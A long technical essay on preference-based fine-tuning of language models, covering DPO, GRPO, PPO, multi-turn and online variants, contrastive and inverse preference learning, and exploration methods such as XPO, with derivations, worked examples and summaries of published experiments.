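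But that argument assumes someone supplies correct token scores, whereas a DPO model has to infer them from labels on whole responses. By line 12, the inferred scores add up to the implicit reward of the response, so spreading that reward over the tokens doesn't change which policy is best and can only help PPO find it. Some of RTO's advantage may also come from combining two reward signals, since the PPO baseline had only one.

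### Searching for responses

If a DPO model's probabilities encode values, they should be useful for search. Systems that search while generating text often train a separate value function, then look for the continuation with the highest total of rewards so far plus the value of the state reached. Under the KL-regularised objective, each step also includes β log π_ref. Substituting line 11 into this total leaves β times the log-probability of the new tokens under π⋆, plus the constant V(s₀). Searching for a high total is therefore the same as searching for text that is probable under the optimal policy.

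Beam search is a simple way to do this. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses, called beams, and extends all of them at each step. Rafailov and colleagues tried it on 256 test prompts from the Reddit data, with DPO models trained at three values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the ones people had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

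They interpret the decline as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward. The results fit that interpretation but don't establish it. Their chart covers only DPO models, so it can't show how much the same search would have improved the supervised model.

### Why preferred responses can become less probable

DPO often lowers the probability of preferred and rejected responses together, as earlier examples showed. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an identity. If responses come from the reference policy, their average implicit reward is

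E[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).  (13)

The average therefore starts at zero and becomes negative once the policy differs from the reference policy. Developers commonly make the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the fine-tuned model closely reproduces the distribution of those responses, line 13 applies to them, and their average log-probability has to fall.

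The three-response example used to derive DPO shows how this can happen when training succeeds. Suppose the response pairs are sampled from that example's reference policy and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. At the optimum with β = 1, the average implicit reward is −0.04 for preferred responses and −0.45 for rejected ones. Some preferred responses are only the better of two mediocre ones, and the optimal policy moves probability from them to the best response.

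In the Reddit experiment, when supervised fine-tuning came first, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell while the gap between them grew. Without supervised fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward for preferred responses stayed above zero. The identity explains this pattern well, but it holds for every policy that differs from the reference, including one that has moved its probability to terrible responses outside the dataset. A falling likelihood therefore does not show whether training succeeded or failed. Rafailov and colleagues warn that shifting probability away from all the data could cause overfitting.

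The explanation is also not specific to tokens. Line 13 is written for a single next token, but it is equally true of whole responses, so the bandit view can explain the decline too. A related problem occurs in reinforcement learning on fresh samples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that under GRPO the probability of some correct responses rises too little or even falls.

### The objection that the tokens do no work

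Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the token-level MDP is so degenerate that training a language model in it hardly needs reinforcement learning. They discuss GRPO as DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, where a program scores each response 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

They object to two assumptions. First, the state is only a record of the model's past actions, whereas in most reinforcement learning problems the learner acts on a world with a state of its own. Second, the algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens and never asks what each intermediate state was worth. They then simplify GRPO's objective in five steps:

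1. Remove the KL penalty, because other researchers have found that it has little effect.
2. Assume that token probabilities have changed so little since sampling that GRPO's limit on large changes never applies.
3. Take the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token in a response.
4. Pad all responses to the same length, so that dividing by length affects them equally.
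5. Separate the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

For samples from the current policy, and leaving out a constant factor, the gradient is then the average of

A⁺ Σ ∇ log π(y|x) over correct responses + A⁻ Σ ∇ log π(y|x) over incorrect responses,  (14)

where A⁺ is positive and A⁻ is negative. The first part is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and the second does the reverse for its mistakes. If two of eight responses are correct, A⁺ is 1.73 and A⁻ is −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, both weights are zero. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

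They compared GRPO with fixed-weight versions of this method, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 0.6 to 65 per cent for the smaller model and from 22.7 to 85 per cent for the larger, with little difference between methods. Training on correct answers alone worked about as well as GRPO.

On Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, the differences were larger. Accuracy rose from 4.5 to about 45 per cent for the smaller model and from 9.7 to about 70 per cent for the larger. Training on correct answers did slightly better than GRPO with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Training only on mistakes did much worse. Each comparison used only two random seeds, so moderate differences between the methods could easily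 have gone unnoticed.

The padding in step 4 also removes differences in response length, which Samineni and colleagues consider important elsewhere. The original form of GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. They use this to explain why responses grow longer during training, which DeepSeek had credited to better reasoning. On Countdown, incorrect responses did get longer, while correct ones stayed about the same length.

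Their algebra is sound under these assumptions, but "supervised" is a questionable name for the result, because line 14 is a policy gradient computed on the model's own samples. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO directly from the policy gradient theorem. If the only reward comes at the end, every token leads to the same final reward, so giving each token equal credit is a standard estimate that is correct on average, though noisy.

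The supervised methods that matched GRPO were iterative, meaning that they kept drawing new samples from the current policy. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, instead sampled answers once from Qwen3-4B-Base and fine-tuned on the correct ones. On a synthetic counting task with at most 100 training prompts, GRPO beat this method by 8 to 11 percentage points. Resampling in three rounds recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Chaudhry notes that these results do not contradict those of Samineni and colleagues, whose methods resampled throughout.

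### Credit assignment in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller's *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) answers the charge that GRPO gives every token the same credit. They prove that when several responses in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a response. Suppose three of six responses share an opening and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each have 0.5. The shared opening appears in all three updates, so its net credit depends on those responses' average reward of 0.33. That is below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO makes the opening less probable, even though it led to the best response in the group.

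The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. In a training run with groups of six responses, 99.8 per cent of groups had some shared opening. That figure overstates how much credit GRPO assigns, since even one shared token counts, but the shared portion grew substantially during training. The same cancellation occurs in DPO when the preferred and rejected responses begin with the same tokens. Both algorithms compute one weight per response, and finer credit comes only from the tokens that responses share.

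For the remaining tokens, the uniform weight adds noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into a part due to its own contribution and a part due to all the other tokens. In a long response, the second part can be far larger. Researchers have proposed many remedies. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists versions of GRPO that score segments of a response or give more weight to tokens where the model was uncertain.

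Such remedies may not be worth the extra computation. Singh and colleagues ran 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward based on sampled continuations beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91 per cent of all generated tokens. The method finished 14.3 points behind GRPO with equal numbers of tokens and 7.8 points behind with equal training time. None of four methods with finer credit assignment beat GRPO when given the same training time. The tests used maths problems with solutions of at most 768 tokens, and credit for individual steps may help more in longer tasks.

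Treating a whole single response as one action does not distinguish DPO from GRPO, because both methods multiply the response's log-probability gradient by a single number (lines 8 and 14). GRPO computes that number from the rewards of freshly sampled responses, while DPO computes it from the policy's current margin on a recorded pair. PPO's value function can give tokens different credit, but PPO usually works on the same token-level MDP. If solving a bandit problem means that DPO is not reinforcement learning, then neither is GRPO, nor is much of what developers do with PPO.

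## When a whole response or conversation can count as one action

For a single response, the bandit and token-level derivations give the same DPO loss because only the model's tokens change the text. In a conversation or a task with tools, a user or a program also writes part of the text. Rafailov and colleagues suggested in *From r to Q⋆* that DPO might suit such multi-turn tasks, but their proof assumes that the model's choice of token fully determines the next state. Developers have since applied DPO to whole conversations and to full records of agents searching the web. Whether the derivation still holds there depends on how the environment behaves and on what the raters judge.

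### What the one-step reduction requires

A developer can treat a sequence of tokens as one action, without changing the optimal policy or the loss, if five conditions hold.

1. The model's own tokens determine every transition. Choosing a response then fixes the whole sequence, and the policy can give each sequence whatever probability line 3 prescribes. If a user writes every second message, the policy controls only part of a conversation's probability.

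2. Both sequences in a pair start from the same state. Otherwise their values of β log Z(x) don't cancel.

3. The reward depends on the completed sequence and on nothing that happens later. The value at the end of each sequence is then zero. Summaries meet this condition if raters judge the text. Medical advice does not if the label records whether the patient recovered, because luck then affects the label.

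4. Later rewards count in full. With a discount factor γ below 1, line 11 becomes r(sₜ, aₜ) = β log(π⋆(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) + V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁). The intermediate values then cancel only if each step's reward has a weight of γᵗ. The log-ratios get the same weights, so they no longer add up to the log-ratio of the whole response. With γ = 0.99, the 500th token would count for less than 1 per cent as much as the first.

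5. The KL penalty adds up over tokens. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two policies over whole responses equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token. A developer who penalised some tokens more than others would be maximising something other than line 1.

Single-turn text generation meets all five conditions when raters judge the finished text.

### When the environment responds at random

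Suppose that a user or a program replies to each of the model's messages in a way the model can't predict. An action can now be a whole message, and the next state includes the reply. The value of an action depends on the average over possible replies, so line 11 becomes

r(sₜ, aₜ) = β log(π⋆(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) + V(sₜ) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)].  (15)

Adding this up over a whole trajectory gives

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ β log(π⋆(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) + V(s₀) + Σ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]).  (16)

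The last sum is a residual that doesn't appear in line 12. Each term is the value of the state that followed minus the value expected before the reply arrived, so the residual measures luck. V(s₀) cancels between two trajectories with the same start, but the residual does not, because one trajectory may be luckier than the other.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derived this residual and a limit on its size. With at least 90 per cent probability, it is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next-state values. If a conversation has ten replies and the value after each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is about 1.3. Replies that differ only in wording hardly change the value, so they add little to the residual.

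Luck can do harm even in a single decision. Let β = 1, and let the reference policy choose each of two actions half the time. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives 1.5 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, for an average of −0.65. The optimal policy weights each action by the exponential of its average reward, so it chooses the gamble with probability e^(−0.65)/(e^(−0.65) + e), or 16 per cent.

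Now suppose raters compare the outcomes of the two actions and follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prefer a winning gamble to the safe payment 62 per cent of the time and almost never prefer a losing one. Overall, they choose the gamble in 56 per cent of comparisons (0.9 × 0.62). DPO fits this figure exactly, so the trained policy gambles 56 per cent of the time.

| | Probability of gambling | Expected reward | Score on line 1 |
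|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Optimal policy | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| DPO on labelled outcomes | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Training has made the policy worse than the reference policy, even though the data cover both actions, the policy can represent the optimum and the labels are unlimited. A smaller β makes the error larger. With β = 0.1, the DPO policy would gamble 92 per cent of the time, while the optimal policy would do so less than once in ten million decisions.

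Luck does not even out over many comparisons, even though the residual averages zero for each action, because the logistic function flattens out for large differences. Raters' choices show that −20 is worse than 1, but show little about how much worse. If the loss were 5 instead of 20, raters would still choose the gamble 56 per cent of the time, although the optimal policy would then gamble 46 per cent of the time.

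Luck does less damage when it is symmetrical. Suppose an action is worse than its alternative by 1 on average, and luck adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Raters would prefer it 31 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent without luck. DPO would choose the worse action slightly too often but would still favour the better one.

In principle, RLHF avoids the error because a reward model can score each outcome separately, and PPO then averages those scores over the outcomes it samples. In practice, the reward model would have trouble learning the size of the loss, because raters would prefer a reward of −20 to a reward of 1 only about once in 1.3 billion comparisons. If the reward model estimated the loss at 5 instead of 20, PPO would train the policy to gamble 46 per cent of the time.

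The example counts against DPO only if the goal is a high expected reward. A policy that always gambles wins 56 per cent of its comparisons with one that always plays safe, so it is the von Neumann winner. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses preferences over whole conversations as the goal. Its algorithm, MTPO, uses a Q-function built from preferences to split the problem into a separate update at each state. Someone who cares about the size of a rare loss would need a different goal.

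### What masking fixes

Developers training on a conversation usually mask the tokens written by the user or tools, meaning they leave them out of the loss. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), for example, the model's actions are questions about missing details, tool calls and closing messages, while the user's words and the tools' results are part of the state. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) likewise computes a multi-turn DPO loss only on the model's tokens.

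The algebra supports treating a whole conversation as one action. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for its own messages and the environment's probabilities for the replies. Given the same conversation so far, the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of π to π_ref. If a developer doesn't mask the replies, the loss instead uses the language model's own probabilities for them, which generally don't cancel because they change during training.

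In the gamble, an unmasked training loss would also train the model to predict a win. If the reference model predicts the odds correctly and raters compare every pair of outcomes, the trained model would gamble 60 per cent of the time and predict a win almost every time it did, although the true chance of losing would still be one in ten. This happens because applying line 3 to whole trajectories treats the outcome of the gamble as part of the policy's choice.

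Masking removes the false prediction but not the residual. The 56 per cent figure is already based on a masked loss. Pairs that compare a winning gamble with a losing one don't remove the residual either, because both trajectories contain the same action and their log-ratios cancel.

### Different starting points and unfinished trajectories

Even without randomness, DPO can go wrong when the responses being compared answer different prompts. Suppose an easy prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 3 and 2, and a hard prompt has two with rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy gives the better response to each prompt a probability of 73 per cent.

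Raters prefer the worse response to the easy prompt over the better response to the hard prompt 73 per cent of the time, because its reward is higher by 1. But their implicit rewards are −0.62 and 0.38 respectively, so DPO's formula predicts 27 per cent. Training on this pair would make the worse response to the easy prompt more probable and the better response to the hard prompt less probable. DPO's formula omits the difference between the two prompts' values of β log Z(x), which is 2.

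Unfinished trajectories cause a similar problem with the final state. If a trajectory stops at state s_k, its total reward is the sum of the log-ratio terms plus V(s₀) − V(s_k). The value of the final state generally differs between the two trajectories being compared, so these values don't cancel even when both start from the same state.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. In one clip it moves towards the goal and in another it moves away, but it doesn't reach the goal in either. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so raters who add up rewards would choose between them at random. If the clips start from the same state, DPO on these labels would teach the robot to be indifferent between the two directions.

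Most people would prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal, because they consider how well the robot is likely to do later. That preference makes the comparison informative again, but explaining it requires a different model of how people choose.

### Preferences about decisions

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes that raters judge by regret, which is how far each action falls short of what the best policy would achieve from the same state. Under the KL-regularised objective, the negative of a trajectory's regret is Σ β log(π⋆(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)). The starting value, the final value and the residual drop out because regret compares each action with the value of its own state and averages over everything that might follow.

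Substituting this sum into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the masked multi-turn DPO loss, which Hejna and colleagues describe as "essentially a multi-step generalization of DPO". This loss, which fails when labels are based on outcomes, is therefore correct when they are based on regret. In the gamble, a rater who knew the odds would prefer playing safe in 84 per cent of comparisons, however the gamble turned out, and DPO would then find the optimal policy.

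Ordinary DPO is the one-step case. When two responses answer the same prompt and nothing follows, regret and reward differ only by the value of the prompt, so preference models based on either predict the same choices.

CPL's guarantee holds only with unlimited comparisons, raters who know which actions are best, and a known discount factor. With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well, as with DPO. Hejna and colleagues therefore give rejected segments less weight, which favours policies that make the recorded actions probable.

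CPL was tested on six simulated robot tasks, using segments of 64 steps. With one comparison per segment and direct readings of the robot's state, it did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learned a reward and then applied offline reinforcement learning. When learning from images, CPL trained 1.6 times as fast as that method, with less than a quarter of the parameters. However, the preference labels were generated from regret using a fully trained agent, so these tests assumed that CPL's regret-based model of preference was right.

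Results with human labels were mixed. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, CPL scored 48 and the method with a learned reward scored 72. In a hopping task with 100 comparisons, CPL scored 109 and the other method scored 89. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the regret model didn't fit the walking data, because a single person had labelled it using rules planned in advance.

Inverse preference learning (IPL) keeps the assumption that raters compare total rewards and estimates the term that DPO lacks. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, train a Q-function and calculate the reward it implies for each step as Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. They fit these implied rewards to the preference labels while an offline reinforcement learning algorithm updates the values. In the gamble, IPL would learn one value for winning and another for losing, then average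 them. The developer needs enough recorded transitions to estimate that average, because using only the observed next state would bring the residual back.

IPL also needs a penalty on large rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, but it does change the Q-function, which can then grow without limit. Removing the penalty cut the score on one simulated hopping task from 74 to 10. With the penalty, IPL equalled or beat a method with a separate reward model on six of eight tasks labelled by people.

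Hejna and Sadigh show that IPL becomes DPO when each segment has one step and both segments start from the same state. Otherwise, IPL has to learn values by repeatedly applying a Bellman equation, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. DPO can avoid this only because a single response has no uncertain future to average over.

### Multi-turn versions of DPO

The simplest way to use DPO on conversations is to treat everything before the last reply as the prompt. This meets the conditions for the reduction, but it trains only the last reply, in conversations where another policy wrote the earlier ones. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, point out that when the model is in use, the history contains its own earlier replies and may look quite different from the histories in training. A model trained this way also gets no credit for asking a question that leads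 to a better answer two turns later.

Another approach applies the DPO loss to whole trajectories. Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) did this early on for agents, "without rigorous proof", according to *SDPO* (2025). Xiong and colleagues supplied a proof for the case in which the environment is deterministic. Their agents solve maths problems by writing code, and the same code normally gives the same output, so the residual is zero. (Their printed loss swaps the preferred and rejected trajectories, which would train the model in the wrong direction.)

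Xiong and colleagues combined this loss with pairs collected in several rounds and labelled only by checking final answers. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on MATH, a harder set of problems.

For random environments such as human users, they propose training a value network to estimate the residual and adding that estimate to the loss as a margin for each pair. They leave this to future work but note that it would make the difference between direct preference learning and classical deep reinforcement learning "less clear". Their theoretical guarantee for random environments also relies on an estimate of how the environment behaves.

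*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) changes the objective instead. Its method, DMPO, penalises differences in how often the two policies reach each state-action pair. This makes the partition function the same constant for all states, but it still appears once per turn, so it wouldn't cancel between trajectories of different lengths. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights, which amounts to assuming that raters judge average reward per turn.

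The resulting loss looks like masked DPO with more weight on early turns. In a trajectory of ten turns with γ = 0.9, the first turn has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. The intermediate values cancel when transitions are deterministic and rewards are undiscounted, so Shi, Yuan and colleagues go too far when they justify the change by saying that DPO's partition function can't cancel over several turns. *SDPO* disputes DMPO's use of the Bradley–Terry model.

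DMPO doesn't solve the problem of random replies. Its formula for the optimum would make winning gambles far more common relative to losing ones, but no policy can change the odds. When there is only one decision, the DMPO loss is the same as DPO's, so a policy trained with it would also gamble 56 per cent of the time. Shi, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is an approximation when replies are random. They also say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in that case, but CPL's can if raters judge by regret.

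In experiments, DMPO's advantage over DPO was usually small. With noisy rejected trajectories, it raised Llama-2-7B's average reward from 0.641 to 0.666 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, but lowered it from 0.474 to 0.433 on familiar household tasks in ALFWorld. With cleaner data, ETO scored 0.698 on WebShop and DMPO scored 0.701, compared with 0.642 for PPO. DMPO helped most with long rejected trajectories, which made DPO's performance fall quickly.

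Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, does handle random users. It picks a turn in a conversation, samples two replies from the current policy, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores each complete conversation. The difference between the scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference between the two replies' Q-values. REFUEL then fits the policy's log-ratios to these differences by minimising

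((1/η)[log(π(y|s)/π_old(y|s)) − log(π(y′|s)/π_old(y′|s))] − [R − R′])²,  (17)

where y and y′ are the two replies, s is the conversation so far, R and R′ are the final scores, π_old is the policy before the update, and η sets the size of the update.

The squared error matters because its best fit is the average of the targets, so lucky and unlucky outcomes average out. In the gamble, the average difference in reward is −1.65, and one update from the uniform policy with η = 1 gives the correct gambling probability of 16 per cent. IPO also uses a squared error, but a policy trained with it would gamble 52 per cent of the time because its win-or-lose labels don't record the size of the loss.

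REFUEL's guarantee assumes that the fit is accurate and that the policy's own conversations cover those a good policy would have. The method also has to continue a conversation twice from the same point. Gao and colleagues call this trivial for text, because one can feed the model the same history again. But a real user can't repeat a conversation without remembering the first attempt, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B to play the user. In simulation, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL outperformed Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations, and its lead over DPO was larger in later turns.

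### Agents trained with plain DPO

Despite these problems, plain DPO on whole trajectories has worked for some agents. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful trajectories from stronger models. This model then attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO, and used a loss that does not correct for randomness in the environment.

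| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

DPO improved all six scores, by 2.2 points on average. The final model scored higher than WebExplorer-8B, a model of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lower on the other three. The supervised stage had already produced most of this performance, so the comparison provides little evidence about DPO itself.

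Online reinforcement learning has sometimes added more. In scores that Zhou and colleagues collected from other teams, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 gained between 7 and 16 points on four benchmarks, while DeepDive-9B gained 3 points on one and less than 1 on another, and lost slightly on a third. The models differed in size and training data, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

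Cost was the main reason for avoiding online training. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, 50 steps of GRPO cost about 350 dollars in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* also used DPO, partly because it lets developers collect data and train the model on separate machines.

The gamble helps explain why DPO could work here. Questions with a known answer have only two outcomes, right or wrong, so there is no rare disaster whose severity the labels would fail to reflect. Suppose one search strategy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and a developer keeps only pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed. In the kept pairs that compare the two strategies, the better one wins 69 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy would choose it only 55 per cent of the time, so DPO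 exaggerates the difference but gets the direction right. The strategy with the higher success rate always wins most of these pairs when there is a single choice with two outcomes.

Other features of OffSeeker probably helped. Both trajectories in a pair began with the same question and came from the model that served as the reference policy. Search results are fairly stable from one attempt to the next, and an agent that makes a poor search can usually try another. The judge scored the reasoning as well as the answer, which makes its preferences more like judgements of regret.

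Pairing the best attempt with the worst would be dangerous in a task with rare, large losses. If a developer sampled eight attempts at the gamble from the reference policy and paired them this way, the two attempts would involve different actions about two-thirds of the time. The gamble would be the preferred action in 99 per cent of those pairs, because most sets of eight contain a win and no loss. An agent that makes payments or deletes files faces risks of this kind, and benchmarks that only test finding answers can't show how well DPO would prepare it for them.

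## What changes when the policy generates its own training data

Zhou and colleagues trained OffSeeker on pairs the model itself had produced, but they collected the pairs only once, before DPO began. Online DPO collects new pairs as the policy changes. Each round has four steps.

1. The current policy, π_t, writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A judge picks the better response. The judge can be a person, a reward model or another language model.
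3. The developer adds the new pairs to the earlier ones, or replaces the earlier ones with them.
4. Training minimises the DPO loss in line 7 on these pairs. The resulting policy, π_{t+1}, writes the next batch.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that keeps every earlier pair. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that trains only on the newest batch. Both versions keep the original reference policy and treat the pairs as ordinary data in step 4, so the training code within a round is the same as for offline DPO. But the derivation of line 7 assumed a dataset fixed in advance, and here each policy determines the data for the next.

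### When the sampler does not move the optimum

For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂, let p be the probability that the judge prefers y₁, and let u be the difference between their implicit rewards. The expected DPO loss on the pair is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u),  (18)

which is lowest when σ(u) = p. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, π⋆ meets this condition for every pair at once, by line 6. A different sampler changes how often each pair appears, but that only reweights a sum whose terms all reach their minimum at the same policy.

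The example used to derive DPO had three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an optimal policy of (0.43, 0.10, 0.47). When the reference policy generates both responses in a pair, 20 per cent of pairs compare the first response with the third and 30 per cent compare the first with the second. When the optimal policy generates them, the figures are 41 and 8 per cent. The same policy minimises the DPO loss in both cases.

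The argument that DPO's optimum does not depend on the sampler requires a fixed reference policy, labels from a fixed Bradley–Terry model, a sampler that gives every response some probability, and a network that can represent π⋆. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry condition is necessary, because if preferences depart from the model at all, some change of sampler will change DPO's optimum, even with unlimited data. IPO's optimum can change with the sampler even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because it depends on each response's average chance of beating the sampled ones.

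The sampler can still affect how fast training approaches the optimum. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studies policies with a separate adjustable score for each response. With uniform sampling, each step shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. Two mixed samplers achieve quadratic convergence, in which each step roughly squares the error, so that 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001.

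### Why fresh samples save labels

With a limited number of labels, the sampler also affects how accurate the result is. Kim and colleagues analyse this for policies of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a list of numerical features of the response. Pairs say little about a feature that hardly varies among the sampled responses. Kim and colleagues therefore measure coverage by how much more the features vary under the optimal policy than under the sampler. Let C(r) be the worst value of this ratio for any sampler whose parameters lie within a distance r of the optimum. If the policy is at distance r_k before a round with n pairs, then with high probability its distance afterwards satisfies

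r_{k+1}² ≤ c · C(r_k)/n,  (19)

where c depends on the number of features, the size of the rewards and β, and grows slowly with n. C(r) is at most e^(2r), so it falls quickly as the policy improves. A better policy writes more informative pairs, and those pairs produce a still better policy.

Suppose that C(r) = e^(2r), c/n = 0.001 and the policy starts at a distance of 3. Line 19 then limits its distance to 0.64 after one round, 0.06 after two and 0.03 after three. If the learner drew all three batches from the initial policy instead, the limit would be 0.37.

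Kim and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid this requirement in the worst case. Let R be the largest distance the policy class allows. A learner that samples only from the initial policy needs on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs to get within ε of the optimum. Online DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε), ignoring some logarithmic factors. If C(R) is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.01, that is about 100 million pairs offline and 250,000 online.

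The theorem assumes that the judge's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimal policy, and that the optimal policy's responses vary in every feature. It assumes that C(r) grows regularly with r, though a suitable upper bound can take the place of C(r). The comparison also needs β to be small enough to keep the true rewards bounded, and every batch must be larger than roughly C(R). A language model is not a linear function of fixed features, so the numbers above don't carry over, although the feedback between better policies and better data plausibly does.

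The lower bound applies to pairs that the initial policy generated. A dataset from another source may have much better coverage. For example, Kim and colleagues draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to vary every feature. This method reaches the target accuracy in two rounds without depending on C(R). A developer could collect the designed half before training, but would first have to calculate the distribution from the features of every possible response to every prompt.

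### Responses that the policy never tries

Kim and colleagues' theorem is of little use when C(R) is enormous. Xie and colleagues show how this can happen with only two responses. Suppose the good response has a reward of 1, the bad one has a reward of 0, β = 0.01, and the reference policy writes the good response about once in 270,000 attempts. By line 3, the optimal policy writes it almost every time. But online DPO will nearly always sample the bad response twice, and comparing a response with itself gives a gradient of zero. With one pair per round, the good response first appears after about 134,000 rounds on average.

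More generally, they show that for any small β, there is a reference policy with which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best score on line 1 for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. Offline DPO and ordinary RLHF with PPO fail in the same way, because none of the three is designed to try unfamiliar responses.

Xie and colleagues' method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), pairs each response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference policy. It then minimises

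α Σ log π(ỹ|x) + the DPO loss,  (20)

where the sum runs over all the reference responses so far and α is a positive constant. The added term makes the reference policy's usual responses less probable, so other responses become more probable.

This is a form of optimism, an established principle of exploration in reinforcement learning. By line 5, a response's implicit reward is its reward minus β log Z(x), the best achievable score for the prompt. The DPO loss fixes the differences in implicit reward between responses that the judge has compared. If all of those responses have low implicit rewards, the policy acts as if the best achievable score were high, which would require some untested response to be much better. The policy earns a high reward if the new response it tries is that good; otherwise, the judge compares it with a reference response and the next update corrects the mistake.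 In the two-response example, XPO would make the good response more probable before sampling it.

Offline methods use the same kind of term with the opposite sign. The pessimistic method of Chen, Li and colleagues raises the probability of a baseline's responses, because a learner with fixed data can't check an optimistic guess. Their online method is optimistic instead.

After T rounds, the best policy XPO has produced falls short of the optimum on line 1 by at most order √(C_cov log|Π|/T), multiplied by factors that depend on the range of rewards and, more weakly, on T. |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. C_cov measures coverage by the best possible sampling distribution instead of by the reference policy. In the two-response example it is at most 2, because the sampling distribution could choose each response half the time. The bound therefore does not contain the exp(1/β)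 factor that can arise with online DPO.

XPO's guarantee requires Bradley–Terry labels, a policy class that contains the optimum, limits on the implicit rewards, and an environment without randomness. For a language model, C_cov could still be very large, since its only general upper limit is the number of possible responses. The loss in line 20 is non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. They did not test XPO on a language model.

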